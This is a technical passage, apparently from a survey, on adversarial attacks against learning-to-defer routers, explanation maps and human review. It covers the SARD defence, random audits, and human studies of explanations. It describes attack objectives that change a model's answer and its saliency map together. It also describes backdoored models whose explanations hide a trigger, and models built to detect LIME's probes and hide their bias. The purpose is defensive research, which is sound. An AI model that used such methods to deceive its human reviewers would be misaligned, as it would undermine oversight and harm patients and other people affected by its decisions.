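Montreuil and colleagues' defence is a training method called SARD, short for smooth adversarial regularized deferral. It applies the idea of adversarial training to the router, replacing each Φ in the sum with

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\rho}, x, j\right) + \nu \max_{|x'_i - x_i| \le e} \left\lVert \Delta_j(x') - \Delta_j(x) \right\rVert$$

Δ_j(x) lists the gaps between the router's score for agent j and its scores for the other agents. The first part rewards good choices on the unaltered image, with the scores divided by a constant ρ. The second part is a penalty proportional to the largest change in the gaps found by searching over perturbations within the budget. The constant ν sets the strength of the penalty.

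Suppose the expert's score is 2.6 and the model's is 2.0, a lead of 0.6. If an allowed perturbation can shift that lead by 1.0, an attacker can reverse the choice. Training that limits the largest possible shift to 0.4 prevents this, but it also makes the router respond less to real differences between images.

The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and a budget of 8/255. All three experts were simulated. Each had a list of categories on which it gave the right answer with probability 0.94, and otherwise it guessed at random. The lists contained 58, 47 and 5 categories, so expert 3 was very weak. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, averaged over four runs.

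| Attack | Ordinary router | SARD | Target's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% | |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% | |
| Towards the model | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Towards expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

The last column suggests that the targeted attacks gave the attacker almost complete control of the ordinary router. When the target was the model, expert 1 or expert 2, the system was almost exactly as accurate as that agent alone, as would happen if nearly every image went to that agent. For expert 3, the figures are consistent with about nine in ten images going to that expert, assuming the system handled the rest as well as usual. A real expert who suddenly received nine-tenths of all cases would be overwhelmed, but the experiment measured only accuracy and did not limit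 anyone's workload.

SARD prevented most of this damage, but under the untargeted attack, the system that deferred to experts was right on 49.8% of images, whereas the model would have been right on 61.0% if it had answered every time. Without an attack, deferring to experts through SARD raised accuracy by 6.0 points over the model alone, about half the 11.8-point gain from the ordinary router.

These comparisons favour the system because Montreuil and colleagues let the perturbation affect only the router and calculated every agent's answers from the unaltered image. They argue that developers can protect each agent separately beforehand. This assumption is fairly reasonable for people when perturbations are small, since Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at this budget at about 90% on similar photographs. But it is far too generous to the model, because an undefended network can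 lose all its accuracy at 8/255. In practice, an attacker would try to change both the model's answer and the route.

Two further experiments used trained networks as experts. One estimated house prices in California, with one expert for each of three regions. Under attack, the ordinary router's typical error rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.41, while SARD's stayed between 0.17 and 0.18. The attack designed to send houses to the Central California expert raised the ordinary router's error only to 0.21. That expert's error over the whole state was 1.85, so the attack cannot have sent it many houses from outside its region. Targeted attacks evidently do not always control the router's choices as they did with the photographs.

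In the other experiment, the system had to find and label objects in photographs, with one expert trained on animals and one on vehicles. An untargeted attack lowered the standard score, on which 100 is perfect, from 44.4 to 9.7 with the ordinary router, but only from 43.9 to 39.0 with SARD. SARD reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs very little in these two tasks, so the loss of 5.8 points on CIFAR-100 may not be typical.

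### What the training guarantee covers

Montreuil and colleagues also proved what happens when training of this kind goes well. Take the system's expected cost under worst-case attacks on the router, and call its distance above the lowest achievable value the excess. In simplified form, the result is

$$\text{excess} \le \varepsilon_0 + 0.69\,\varepsilon_1$$

Here ε₀ is the model's own error minus that of the best model of its type, and ε₁ is the router's training loss minus its minimum. The factor 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and comes from the type of loss used in the experiments. If ε₀ is 0.02 and ε₁ is 0.05, the system's cost is within about 0.055 of the best possible.

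The bound holds if attacks stay within the budget and the family of routers includes some that keep the same ranking of agents, by a clear margin, under every attack within that budget. It compares the trained system with the best one available, which may itself perform poorly. Because the bound is an average over all inputs, it cannot guarantee that a particular scan went to the right person.

The proof concerns a training loss that is hard to minimise, so SARD instead minimises a smoother loss that is never lower. Reducing the smoother loss limits the excess but need not bring it to zero, even with unlimited data.

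### When one network both answers and routes

In a one-stage system, a single network learns to answer and to defer at the same time. For ten categories and three experts, it computes 13 scores. If a category has the highest score, the system gives that label, and if an expert does, it defers to that expert. An attacker who changes the scores can therefore force a wrong label or a bad referral with the same kind of perturbation.

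Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended their defence to this arrangement in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. During training, the computer searches for a separate worst-case perturbation for each of the 13 possible outcomes and penalises the shift each one causes in the score gaps, much as in SARD. They tested the extended defence on CIFAR-10 and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in seven categories, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The targeted attack aimed at a randomly chosen outcome.

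| Data | Attack | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82.67% | 75.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 27.47% | 52.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 19.80% | 68.67% |
| DermaMNIST | None | 83.39% | 81.80% |
| DermaMNIST | Untargeted | 30.82% | 71.12% |
| DermaMNIST | Targeted | 27.08% | 80.65% |

The skin-image experiments, whose results look impressive, used simulated experts instead of dermatologists. Each of the three experts gave the right answer with probability 0.85 on three of the seven categories and guessed at random on the rest. Their answers did not depend on the pixels, so no perturbation could mislead them, whereas a person could be misled by an image designed to deceive people as well as models. On CIFAR-10, the experts were three networks, each trained on part of the data.

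The system's 52.00% on CIFAR-10 is also well below the best robust model's 73.71% at the same budget. The comparison is not quite fair, because the routing experiment used a very small network. But Montreuil and colleagues attacked the system with only one common search procedure, and RobustBench's set of attacks might lower their figures further.

Two further tests involved predicting a number from a table of data. On data about crime in American communities, a targeted attack raised the ordinary system's typical error from 9.96 to 56.74. Robust training held the error under attack to 19.67 but raised the error on unaltered data to 12.09. On insurance data, the robust system's error was about 7.4 with or without an attack, compared with 7.02 for the ordinary system without one.

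Searching for so many perturbations makes training expensive. Compared with ordinary training, one pass through the data takes roughly

$$1 + |A|\,T$$

times as much computation, where |A| is the number of possible outcomes and T is the number of steps in each search. With 13 outcomes and ten steps, that is 131 times as much. Each expert added to the team adds another ten.

Montreuil and colleagues knew of no research on the robustness of learning to defer besides their own. The vulnerability is easy to believe, since a router is a neural network and attackers can fool those. The evidence for the defences will remain weaker until other researchers have attacked them. No experiment has yet measured how these attacks affect a system with human experts.

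### Signals that the attacker does not control

Confidence, suspicion scores and the decisions of trained routers are all calculated from the input. Some systems defer to the expert when two models disagree, but this disagreement also depends on the input, and an attack that fools one network often fools another. An attacker who controls only the input has less influence over signals that come from elsewhere.

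Chance is the simplest of these. A system can send a small random share of cases to the expert regardless of how confident the model is. If it audits a share q of all cases and an attacker submits n altered ones, the probability that the expert sees at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 2% of cases are audited at random, the probability that the expert sees at least one attack is 2% for a single attack, about 51% for 35 attacks and 95% for 150. The probability of detection is lower, because the expert must also recognise the error. Random audits therefore offer little protection against someone who needs to succeed only once, such as a fraudster with one large claim. They work better against someone who sends altered pictures every day, since one discovery can prompt a search for the rest.

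The system has to draw the random number after it receives the input and keep the number secret. If it selected inputs by a published calculation on their contents, an attacker could make tiny changes to an input until it escaped selection. Reserving expert time for audited cases protects the audit from flooding. If audited cases share a queue with deferred ones, an attacker can fill the queue with deferred cases so that the expert doesn't reach the audited ones.

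Independent records are more useful for a single case. An attacker who has altered this year's mammogram may have no access to last year's, to the copy on the scanner or to the code the hospital computed when it took the scan. A router can send the case to an expert whenever the records don't match, however confident the model is. Other facts about a case, such as the age of the account that uploaded a picture, are harder to change than pixels, but a patient attacker can open accounts a year in advance.

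Montreuil and colleagues built the purchase of extra information into the cost rule. Their router chooses an expert and also a source of information for that expert, and pays a fee for each. Obtaining the information is worthwhile if it reduces the expected error by more than its fee. In the earlier example, suppose that last year's scan cuts the expert's chance of error from 0.05 to 0.01 and costs 0.02 to retrieve. The expected cost of consulting the expert then falls from 0.08 to

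$$0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.06$$

On two datasets, their method had the lowest average cost of those compared at every fee they tried, but they did not consider an attacker. The router selects a source from the original input alone, before any further information is retrieved. An altered scan that makes the model appear 99% certain would therefore stop the system from retrieving the old scan. To work as a defence, the system would have to compare the records before routing, or on every case, which is practical only if the check is cheap.

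There is little direct evidence for either safeguard. The case for random audits rests on probability theory, and Montreuil and colleagues' experiments with attacked routers included neither audits nor outside records. The closest experimental support for records comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that side-by-side comparison of synthetic and genuine X-rays helped radiologists who were already looking at the image. They did not test whether a router could use a mismatch with a patient's own earlier scans to choose which cases to send.

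## Explanations shown to the expert, and attacks on them

An expert reviewing a case usually sees the model's answer and often an explanation of it. Experimenters have found that explanations can expose a fooled model or make its wrong answer look reasonable, and an attacker has some influence over which happens.

### How systems produce explanations

The simplest saliency map comes from the same calculation as an attack. For every pixel value x_i, the computer works out how much the score f_c of the model's chosen category would change if that value changed slightly:

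$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The map shows the pixels with the largest values in the brightest colours. Such maps often look like scattered dots. Grad-CAM gives smoother maps. It uses a late layer of the network, where each value covers a large patch of the picture, and highlights the patches that raise the chosen category's score. Grad-CAM appeared in 57.4% of the user studies that Müller (2024) reviewed in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*.

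LIME, another method, doesn't need the network's weights. It divides the picture into patches, hides a random selection of them many times over, and records the score each time. It then fits a simple sum:

$$f_c(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here z_j is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The patches with the largest weights w_j form the explanation.

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* describes an attack that made a network label a jeep as an ambulance. LIME highlighted a region with a red cross, so a reviewer could see what had led to the label. But this kind of map shows only which part of the image the model relied on. If a model mistakes one breed of dog for another, the map highlights the dog, as it would for a correct answer.

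A system can also show similar examples. It finds them by comparing the network's internal values for each picture, which are similar for pictures the network treats alike. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people the three closest training pictures from the category the model had chosen. When the model labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

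Concept scores measure how much an answer depends on something people have a name for, such as stripes. Developers collect pictures with and without stripes and find the direction v in the network's internal values that separates the two groups. If a(x) stands for the internal values of picture x, the score for stripes is the slope of the category score in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla_a f_c(a(x)) \cdot v$$

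A positive score for stripes on "zebra" means that more stripes would strengthen the model's prediction of "zebra". If stripes made no difference to that prediction, a reviewer would have reason to be suspicious. Developers usually combine these scores over many pictures, so the scores are better at revealing a model's systematic flaws than at detecting a single attack.

A language model can also justify an answer in writing. Its reasons may include claims that the reader can check, such as that a mole has a ragged edge, but they may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Some systems instead name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant.

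### Predicting what the model will answer

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps and examples help people anticipate a model's errors in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They divided 160 participants into four groups of 40, which saw no explanation, maps, examples, or both. The 89 photographs were of three kinds: ordinary ones the model classified correctly, ordinary ones it misclassified, and natural adversarial images, which are unaltered but fool the model.

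Participants chose which of two labels the model had given. If the model was wrong, the options were its label and the true category, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for one photograph of an accordion. An algorithm had picked the examples, two pictures from each category, so that a simulated learner would infer the model's label with a probability above 0.8.

Folke and colleagues report the results as regression coefficients, which add up to a number z. The probability of a correct prediction is then

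$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For natural adversarial images without an explanation, z is −1.06, which gives a probability of 26%. Maps raise z by 1.01 to −0.05, which gives 49%. The other coefficients convert to probabilities in the same way, for a typical participant and category.

| Photograph | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, model right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
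| Ordinary, model wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Natural adversarial, model wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the model's answer would match their own, so they did far worse than chance when it was wrong. Maps helped considerably in these cases, but only raised their performance to chance. According to the article's text, maps helped about four times as much as examples, but by its coefficients (1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples), they helped a little over twice as much.

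Both kinds of explanation also made people doubt the model when it was right. Let w be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, and suppose that all the errors are like those on the natural adversarial images. Maps then raise the total number of correct predictions only if

$$0.230\,w > 0.026\,(1 - w), \qquad \text{so} \quad w > \frac{0.026}{0.256} \approx 0.10$$

Maps therefore help overall only if the model is wrong more than about 10% of the time, or about 14% for errors on ordinary photographs. Examples help overall only if the model is wrong nearly half the time, because they hurt almost as much when it is right as they help when it is wrong.

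This calculation treats a missed error and a needless doubt as equally bad. If a missed error is ten times as bad, maps are worthwhile at any error rate above about 1%. The error rate also depends on how cases reach the expert. Cases that the router defers because the model is unsure may easily include one error in ten, whereas a random audit of an accurate model will not.

Predicting a model's answer is also different from checking it. A reviewer who sees "breastplate" under a photograph of an accordion can reject the label without a saliency map. Saliency maps might help a developer learn when to expect such errors, although the effect may be small. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs. Participants were right 60.7% of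 the time after studying examples with maps and 55.1% after studying the same examples without them.

### Judging whether the answer is right

A reviewer normally sees the model's answer and has to accept or reject it. Online workers who did this for a network under attack accepted 22.01% of its answers when they saw whole photographs and 30.80% when they saw only the eight patches that LIME rated most important.

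*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* presents this rise as a benefit, because the explanation made the errors seem more reasonable to users. That is partly right, since the patches sometimes drew attention to an object that really was in the photograph, such as a tripod. In other cases they removed the surroundings and made a wrong label such as "torch" or "honeycomb" plausible, which makes it harder for a reviewer to stop wrong answers. The study design may also exaggerate the effect, since a real system would probably show the map with the full photograph.

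Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 people without special training whether a model's label was correct, and kept the photograph in view. About half of the participants saw everyday objects, and the rest saw dogs of 120 breeds. A third of the pictures in each collection were adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255, and nobody told the participants which. Everyone saw the model's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the participants' accuracy over all the pictures.

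| Shown with the answer and its confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map of the areas that most support the answer | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object, made without the model | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

In the fourth row, a map that contained no information about the model helped people about as much as Grad-CAM saliency maps did, so people may have learned little more from Grad-CAM than the object's location.

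Similar pictures helped with everyday objects. People who saw them were right about 75.07% of the adversarial examples, about four percentage points more than those who saw only the model's confidence. But with dogs, people who saw no explanation were best at rejecting the model's errors on attacked pictures, while maps and similar pictures tended to make people accept those errors. Most participants couldn't tell one breed from a very similar one, so three pictures of the wrong breed looked like support for the wrong label.

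In Folke and colleagues' study, by contrast, maps did better than examples, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Three examples of lorikeets help someone decide whether a bird is a lorikeet, but are less useful for guessing which strange mistake a model has made. Folke and colleagues' participants also saw examples from both categories, which an algorithm had chosen for teaching rather than for similarity to the photograph.

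Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the test on everyday objects with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.67% of the time, compared with 68.00% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. The groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and the participants were experts on the method rather than on the pictures.

Müller found similarly mixed results across 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% a negative effect and 70.2% no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could report different outcomes for different conditions. They also don't account for effect size, so they can't be used to estimate how much a typical map helps.

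The review found that maps helped with tasks about the model, such as finding a flaw or predicting its answer, mostly when the model was wrong. They helped with tasks about the picture, such as deciding whether a scan shows disease, only when the model was right. This is a problem for expert review, because an attack makes the model wrong and the reviewer's task is usually about the picture. Maps seem better suited to developers looking for flaws in a model.

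Domain experts took part in only 8.8% of the studies. Maps usually did not improve medical experts' accuracy, and in one study they led specialists to diagnose disease in normal images.

### Written reasons

A language model can write a fluent defence of almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions from a short table of facts about a person. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

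The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only its predictions. A follow-up analysis suggested that much of this increase came from people following wrong predictions. A smaller share of participants beat the model's accuracy with persuasive explanations (37 of 160) than with predictions alone (24 of 80), but this difference was not significant.

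By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations helped participants avoid a model's errors on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. With the model's answer alone, participants avoided 27.5% of its errors and answered 48.5% of the questions correctly. With reasons written by the model, they avoided 47.5% and answered 72.5% correctly. Explanations by human experts helped less, with figures of 36.2% and 55.5%.

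An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can follow the argument and find any faulty step, but nobody can verify from a table of facts that a student with two absences will pass. Müller cites an earlier review by Fok and Weld, who suggested that explanations help only as far as they allow people to verify the answer. A written description of a tumour would meet this condition if the radiologist could find each feature in the scan.

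*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were very effective at persuading people of answers to scientific reasoning questions, including false ones, even though such questions can be checked. When participants received outside feedback, a model's past record affected how persuasive it was, but their trust was still far from well calibrated. Those who recognised that a model was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. A moderator who rarely learns whether a decision was right has little chance to adjust their trust even this much.

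Another option is to have the model argue for each of two possible answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found, in an exploratory result, that people who read such arguments were more accurate than people who read none on questions where the model's own guess was wrong. In an attacked case, the second argument would at least show the reviewer the true answer, if the system included it among the options.

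### Changing the explanation along with the answer

None of these experiments involved an attack on the explanation itself. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) traces such attacks to Ghorbani and colleagues, who changed the map without changing the network's answer. Their method repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that alters the map most, while keeping the image within the perturbation budget.

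To change both, the attacker adds a term for the explanation to the usual objective and makes the total as small as possible:

$$L(x') = -\log f(\text{target} \mid x') + \lambda \sum_i \left(M_i(x') - T_i\right)^2, \qquad |x'_i - x_i| \le e$$

This works like the attack on detectors, but the second term now pulls the map M towards a map T that the attacker chooses. If the attacker wants a cancerous mole to pass as harmless, T might be the map the system showed for the original photograph. The reviewer then sees a map that outlines the mole, as expected, alongside the wrong diagnosis.

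An example with one pixel shows how an explanation can change while the score hardly moves. Suppose that the score is

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(200x)$$

This is a straight slope covered in tiny ripples, which never shift the score by more than 0.01. The slope at each point is

$$f'(x) = 1 + 2\cos(200x)$$

At x = 0, the slope is 3. At x = 4/255, or about 0.016, the slope is −1, although the score has risen only from 0 to 0.016. A change of four brightness steps has turned a pixel that strongly supported the answer into one that counts against it. Real networks have many thousands of inputs and can be rough in a similar way. Researchers give this as one reason these attacks work.

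*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) shows two adversarial images side by side, each with an explanation map. One map reveals the attacker's target category, but the attacker has manipulated the other so that it no longer does. The researchers propose comparing the map with a prediction of where people would look, but note that attackers can also fool the models that make these predictions.

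Automatic checks of explanations have a similar weakness. A 2018 detector called AmI adjusts the parts of a network that respond to recognisable image features, then compares the adjusted network's answer with the original's. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) shows adversarial examples that AmI missed because both versions gave the same wrong answer.

Some explanations support a wrong answer without any extra work by the attacker. If a system retrieves similar pictures only from the category the model chose, fooling the model also makes the system retrieve pictures from the wrong category. A language model that gives its answer first and then explains it will usually produce a justification for that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

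An attacker who can also tamper with the model has more options. Baniecki and Biecek describe models with a hidden trigger, such as a small sticker in the picture. When the sticker is present, the model gives the wrong answer, but the explanation still looks like the original one. In another attack, a supplier hides its model's bias from LIME, which probes a model with artificially altered inputs. The supplier builds a model that detects these inputs and gives fair outputs on them, but remains biased on real cases. An expert who relies on the supplier's explanation would see no sign of the bias.

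### Which deceptions suit which reviewers

Vadillo and colleagues sort these possibilities by whether the model's answer is right, whether the explanation fits that answer, and how much the reviewer knows. The table summarises what their framework implies for the least and most knowledgeable reviewers.

| Deception | Against a novice | Against an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong reasons | Should work | Should work only if the reasons are plausible |
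| Wrong answer, reasons that match it | Should work | Should fail, because the expert sees that the answer is wrong |
| Wrong answer, ambiguous reasons that also fit the truth | Should work | Has the best chance of producing a wrong decision |
| Wrong answer, reasons that fit neither it nor the truth | May work | Should fail |
| Confirmation of the reviewer's own mistake | Should work | Should work, because the expert already believes it |

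Wrong reasons can do harm even when the model's answer is right, because people often act on the reasons. If a bank correctly rejects a loan application but gives the wrong cause, the applicant will try to fix the wrong problem. In medicine, a correct diagnosis with a false explanation could lead to the wrong treatment. An attacker could also use false reasons to make a fair model look discriminatory, or a discriminatory one look fair.

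Attacks that exploit ambiguity work best when an input supports more than one answer. For example, an attacker might change the model's label for a street scene from "bus" to "bicycle" and make the explanation map highlight a bicycle at the edge of the picture. An expert can see the bicycle, so both the answer and its explanation seem defensible. Similar attacks can work on text, because a review can often be read in more than one way.

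To fool someone with moderate knowledge, an attacker has to make the explanation agree with the features that person recognises. Someone who can't diagnose skin cancer may still know that dark spots matter, and would distrust an explanation that highlighted clear skin. If there is no time to read an explanation, as in a moving car, the attacker only needs to change the model's answer.

An explanation could strengthen the confirmation attack in the last row. If a doctor has mistaken a shadow for a tumour and the model repeats the mistake, a map that highlights the shadow gives the doctor another reason not to look again.

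Vadillo and colleagues partly assume their conclusion about experts, because they define a highly expert user as one who will notice a wrong answer. Real specialists are expert on some cases and close to novices on others, as the mammogram readers' very different scores suggest. Vadillo and colleagues also report no experiment testing the framework.

Nguyen and colleagues' results offer a partial test. The matching pictures helped people reject the model's errors on everyday objects, where almost anyone is an expert, but the same kind of explanation made errors more convincing on dog breeds, where most people are novices. Both results fit the second row of the table. Baniecki and Biecek also describe a test by Schneider and colleagues, in which 140 online participants gave 3,500 judgements on whether a model had correctly rated the sentiment of film reviews. The explanations, which the experimenters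 had manipulated, deceived many of the participants.

### Defences

One defence, smoothing, adds a little random noise to the picture, computes the map, repeats this many times and averages the results. In the one-pixel example, each ripple is about eight brightness steps wide. The average slope over a whole ripple is 1, whether the ripple is centred on the original value or the altered one, so the attacker's change disappears from the explanation. Gan and colleagues added statistical tests that separate stable highlights from accidental ones. According to Baniecki and Biecek, this worked better than plain smoothing in experiments with images and text.

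Another is to average the maps from several methods. Rieger and Hansen found that an attack on one method moved that method's map to the attacker's target but left the average close to the original. With K methods, if the attack shifts one map by an amount D and leaves the others alone, the average shifts by only

$$\frac{D}{K}$$

Averaging the explanations from four methods removes three-quarters of the shift if the attack affects only one of them. However, an attack on one gradient-based method can also fool others of the same kind, and averaging then helps much less. An attacker who knows which methods the system combines can also add a term for each to the attack's objective, or target the average directly.

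Developers can instead train the model so that its explanations are stable. If the slope of the score changes at a rate of at most K per unit of brightness, then for a single pixel

$$|f'(x') - f'(x)| \le K\,|x' - x|$$

In the one-pixel example, K is 400, which is large enough for the slope to fall from 3 to −1. If training reduced K to 20, the same change of four brightness steps could shift the slope by no more than about 0.3. Baniecki and Biecek describe several methods of this kind. Boopathy and colleagues' version made the explanations more stable and the model's answers harder to attack. Wang and other colleagues worked on smoothing the model's surface and found a trade-off between stability and computing time. Newer methods can guarantee that no attack within a given budget will change a particular explanation by more than a set amount.

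Tampered models need a different defence, because the supplier may have trained the model to deceive. Carmichael and Scheirer filtered out the unrealistic inputs that explanation methods such as LIME use to probe a model. They tested this on a model that predicted violent crime in American communities. The model relied on the share of white residents, but the attack had hidden this reliance. After filtering, the explanation again showed that share as the most influential feature.

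Measured gains in stability are hard to compare because some researchers measure how far a map moves in total, while others measure only how much its pattern changes. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests also take too little account of changes in the model's output. If an alteration lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.55, an accurate explanation ought to change. A test that penalises any change in the explanation then measures the network's weakness more than the explanation method's.

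None of the defences that Baniecki and Biecek describe comes with evidence that reviewers make better decisions. Schneider and colleagues ran an experiment with people, but it tested the deception, not a defence against it. In 2023, McCoppin and colleagues still listed as an open question whether more robust explanations improve human performance. Automatic tests are a poor guide to the answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared three standard measures of whether a map highlights the right object with how accurately people judged the model's answers. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so a map can score better on such a measure without helping the person using it.

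## Using the expert's corrections to change the model

An expert who overrules a model fixes one case. If developers also train the model on the correction, the model may get similar cases right that no expert reviews. How much this helps depends on what the expert records and how developers use it in training.

### The path of one correction

Suppose a model is trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals, and the hospital that treats most of the severe cases prints its name in a corner of its scans. The model can lower its training error by relying on the printed name, and nothing in the training discourages that. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites real X-ray models that diagnosed pneumonia partly from hospital tags and did badly on scans from other hospitals.

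Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but had actually learned to react to the questioner's facial expressions. He could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

Now a healthy patient's scan arrives with the tag on it. The model labels it "pneumonia", and the saliency map highlights the corner. The radiologist corrects the label to "healthy" and draws a box around the tag. The system stores the scan with the corrected label and a mask, a grid with a 1 for each pixel inside the box and a 0 for each pixel outside it. Developers then retrain the model and test it again.

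The new test needs scans in which the tag no longer goes with the disease. Suppose 90% of the tagged scans in the usual test set show pneumonia, but only 10% of the untagged ones do. A model that uses only the tag scores 90%, so a corrected model that uses the lungs instead and scores 85% seems worse. If the developers remove the tag from the tagged scans and add it to the others, the first model's score falls to 10% and the second model's stays at 85%.

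### New labels on well-chosen cases

The simplest use of a correction is as a new training label. Experts can't label everything, so in active learning the system picks the cases that should teach the model most. A common rule picks the input on which the model's highest category probability is lowest:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_c f_c(x)$$

The expert labels it, the developers retrain the model, and the system chooses again.

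This rule is poor at finding the tag problem because the model is confident about healthy scans that carry the tag. The system would rarely select them, just as a router with a confidence threshold would rarely defer them. Adding some random or unusual cases makes such errors easier to find.

Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues (2016) built *AI²*, a system for detecting attacks on computer networks. It ranks events by how unusual they look, shows the top few to a security analyst each day, and trains a classifier on the analyst's labels. The classifier then helps choose the next day's events. On 3.6 billion lines of activity records, the system detected nearly three times as many attacks as ranking by unusualness alone, with less than a fifth of the false alarms. The analyst may still never see an attack if the attacker makes every event look ordinary.

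Correct labels can also be slow to remove a model's reliance on a shortcut. If 950 of 1,000 tagged training scans show pneumonia, predicting pneumonia from the tag alone is right 95% of the time. Adding 20 tagged scans that an expert has corrected to "no pneumonia" lowers this only to 93%. The corrected label shows that the model's answer was wrong, but not that the tag caused the error.

### A penalty for the wrong reasons

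The expert's box supplies that missing information. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes the mask as the user's feedback on an explanation, which training passes back to the model. An early way of doing this comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They trained networks to make this total, the loss, as small as possible:

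$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}}$$

With n counting the scans, k the categories and d the pixels, the three terms are

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}$$

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{weights}} = \sum_i w_i^2$$

- The "answers" term is the usual training error. p_nk is the probability the model gives to category k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The term grows when the model gives the correct category a low probability.
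- In the "reasons" term, A_nd is 1 if the expert's box covers pixel d of scan n, and 0 otherwise. The fraction is a slope, which measures how much the logarithms of the model's probabilities change when that pixel changes slightly. Sensitivity inside the box therefore raises the loss, and sensitivity outside it costs nothing.
- The last term keeps the network's weights w_i small, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely.

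The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms of the loss. Ross and colleagues mostly used a λ₁ of 1,000. At that value, a single boxed pixel with a slope of 0.02 adds 0.4 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct answer a probability of 67%. A scan without a box adds nothing to the second term, so experts do not have to mark every scan.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits. The researchers could mark every square exactly because they had placed the squares themselves, and an expert marking images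 with a mouse would be less precise.

The number of marked examples needed varied widely. In a test with tiny coloured images, switching a network from one rule to another took about 1,000, or 5% of the data. When every batch of training images included some marked ones, 50 were enough.

Choosing λ₁ is hard because the images developers set aside for such choices usually contain the same tags as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. If λ₁ is much too large, the network fails to learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

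Heo and colleagues point out a deeper weakness. The penalty measures slopes only at the training images, and a model can be flat there and still depend on the tag. For illustration, let t be the brightness of one tag pixel, which is 0 in scans without the tag and 1 in scans with it. Suppose that the model's score depends on it as follows:

$$f(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3, \qquad f'(t) = 6t(1-t)$$

The slope is 0 at both t = 0 and t = 1, so the penalty is also 0, even though the score rises from 0 to 1 when the tag appears. Heo and colleagues show that the penalty works across all inputs only if training also smooths the whole model heavily, which may reduce accuracy.

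They suggest searching inside the box for the change that does the most harm, and training the model to resist it:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\max_{|d_i|\le e}\ell(f(x + m\odot d), y)$$

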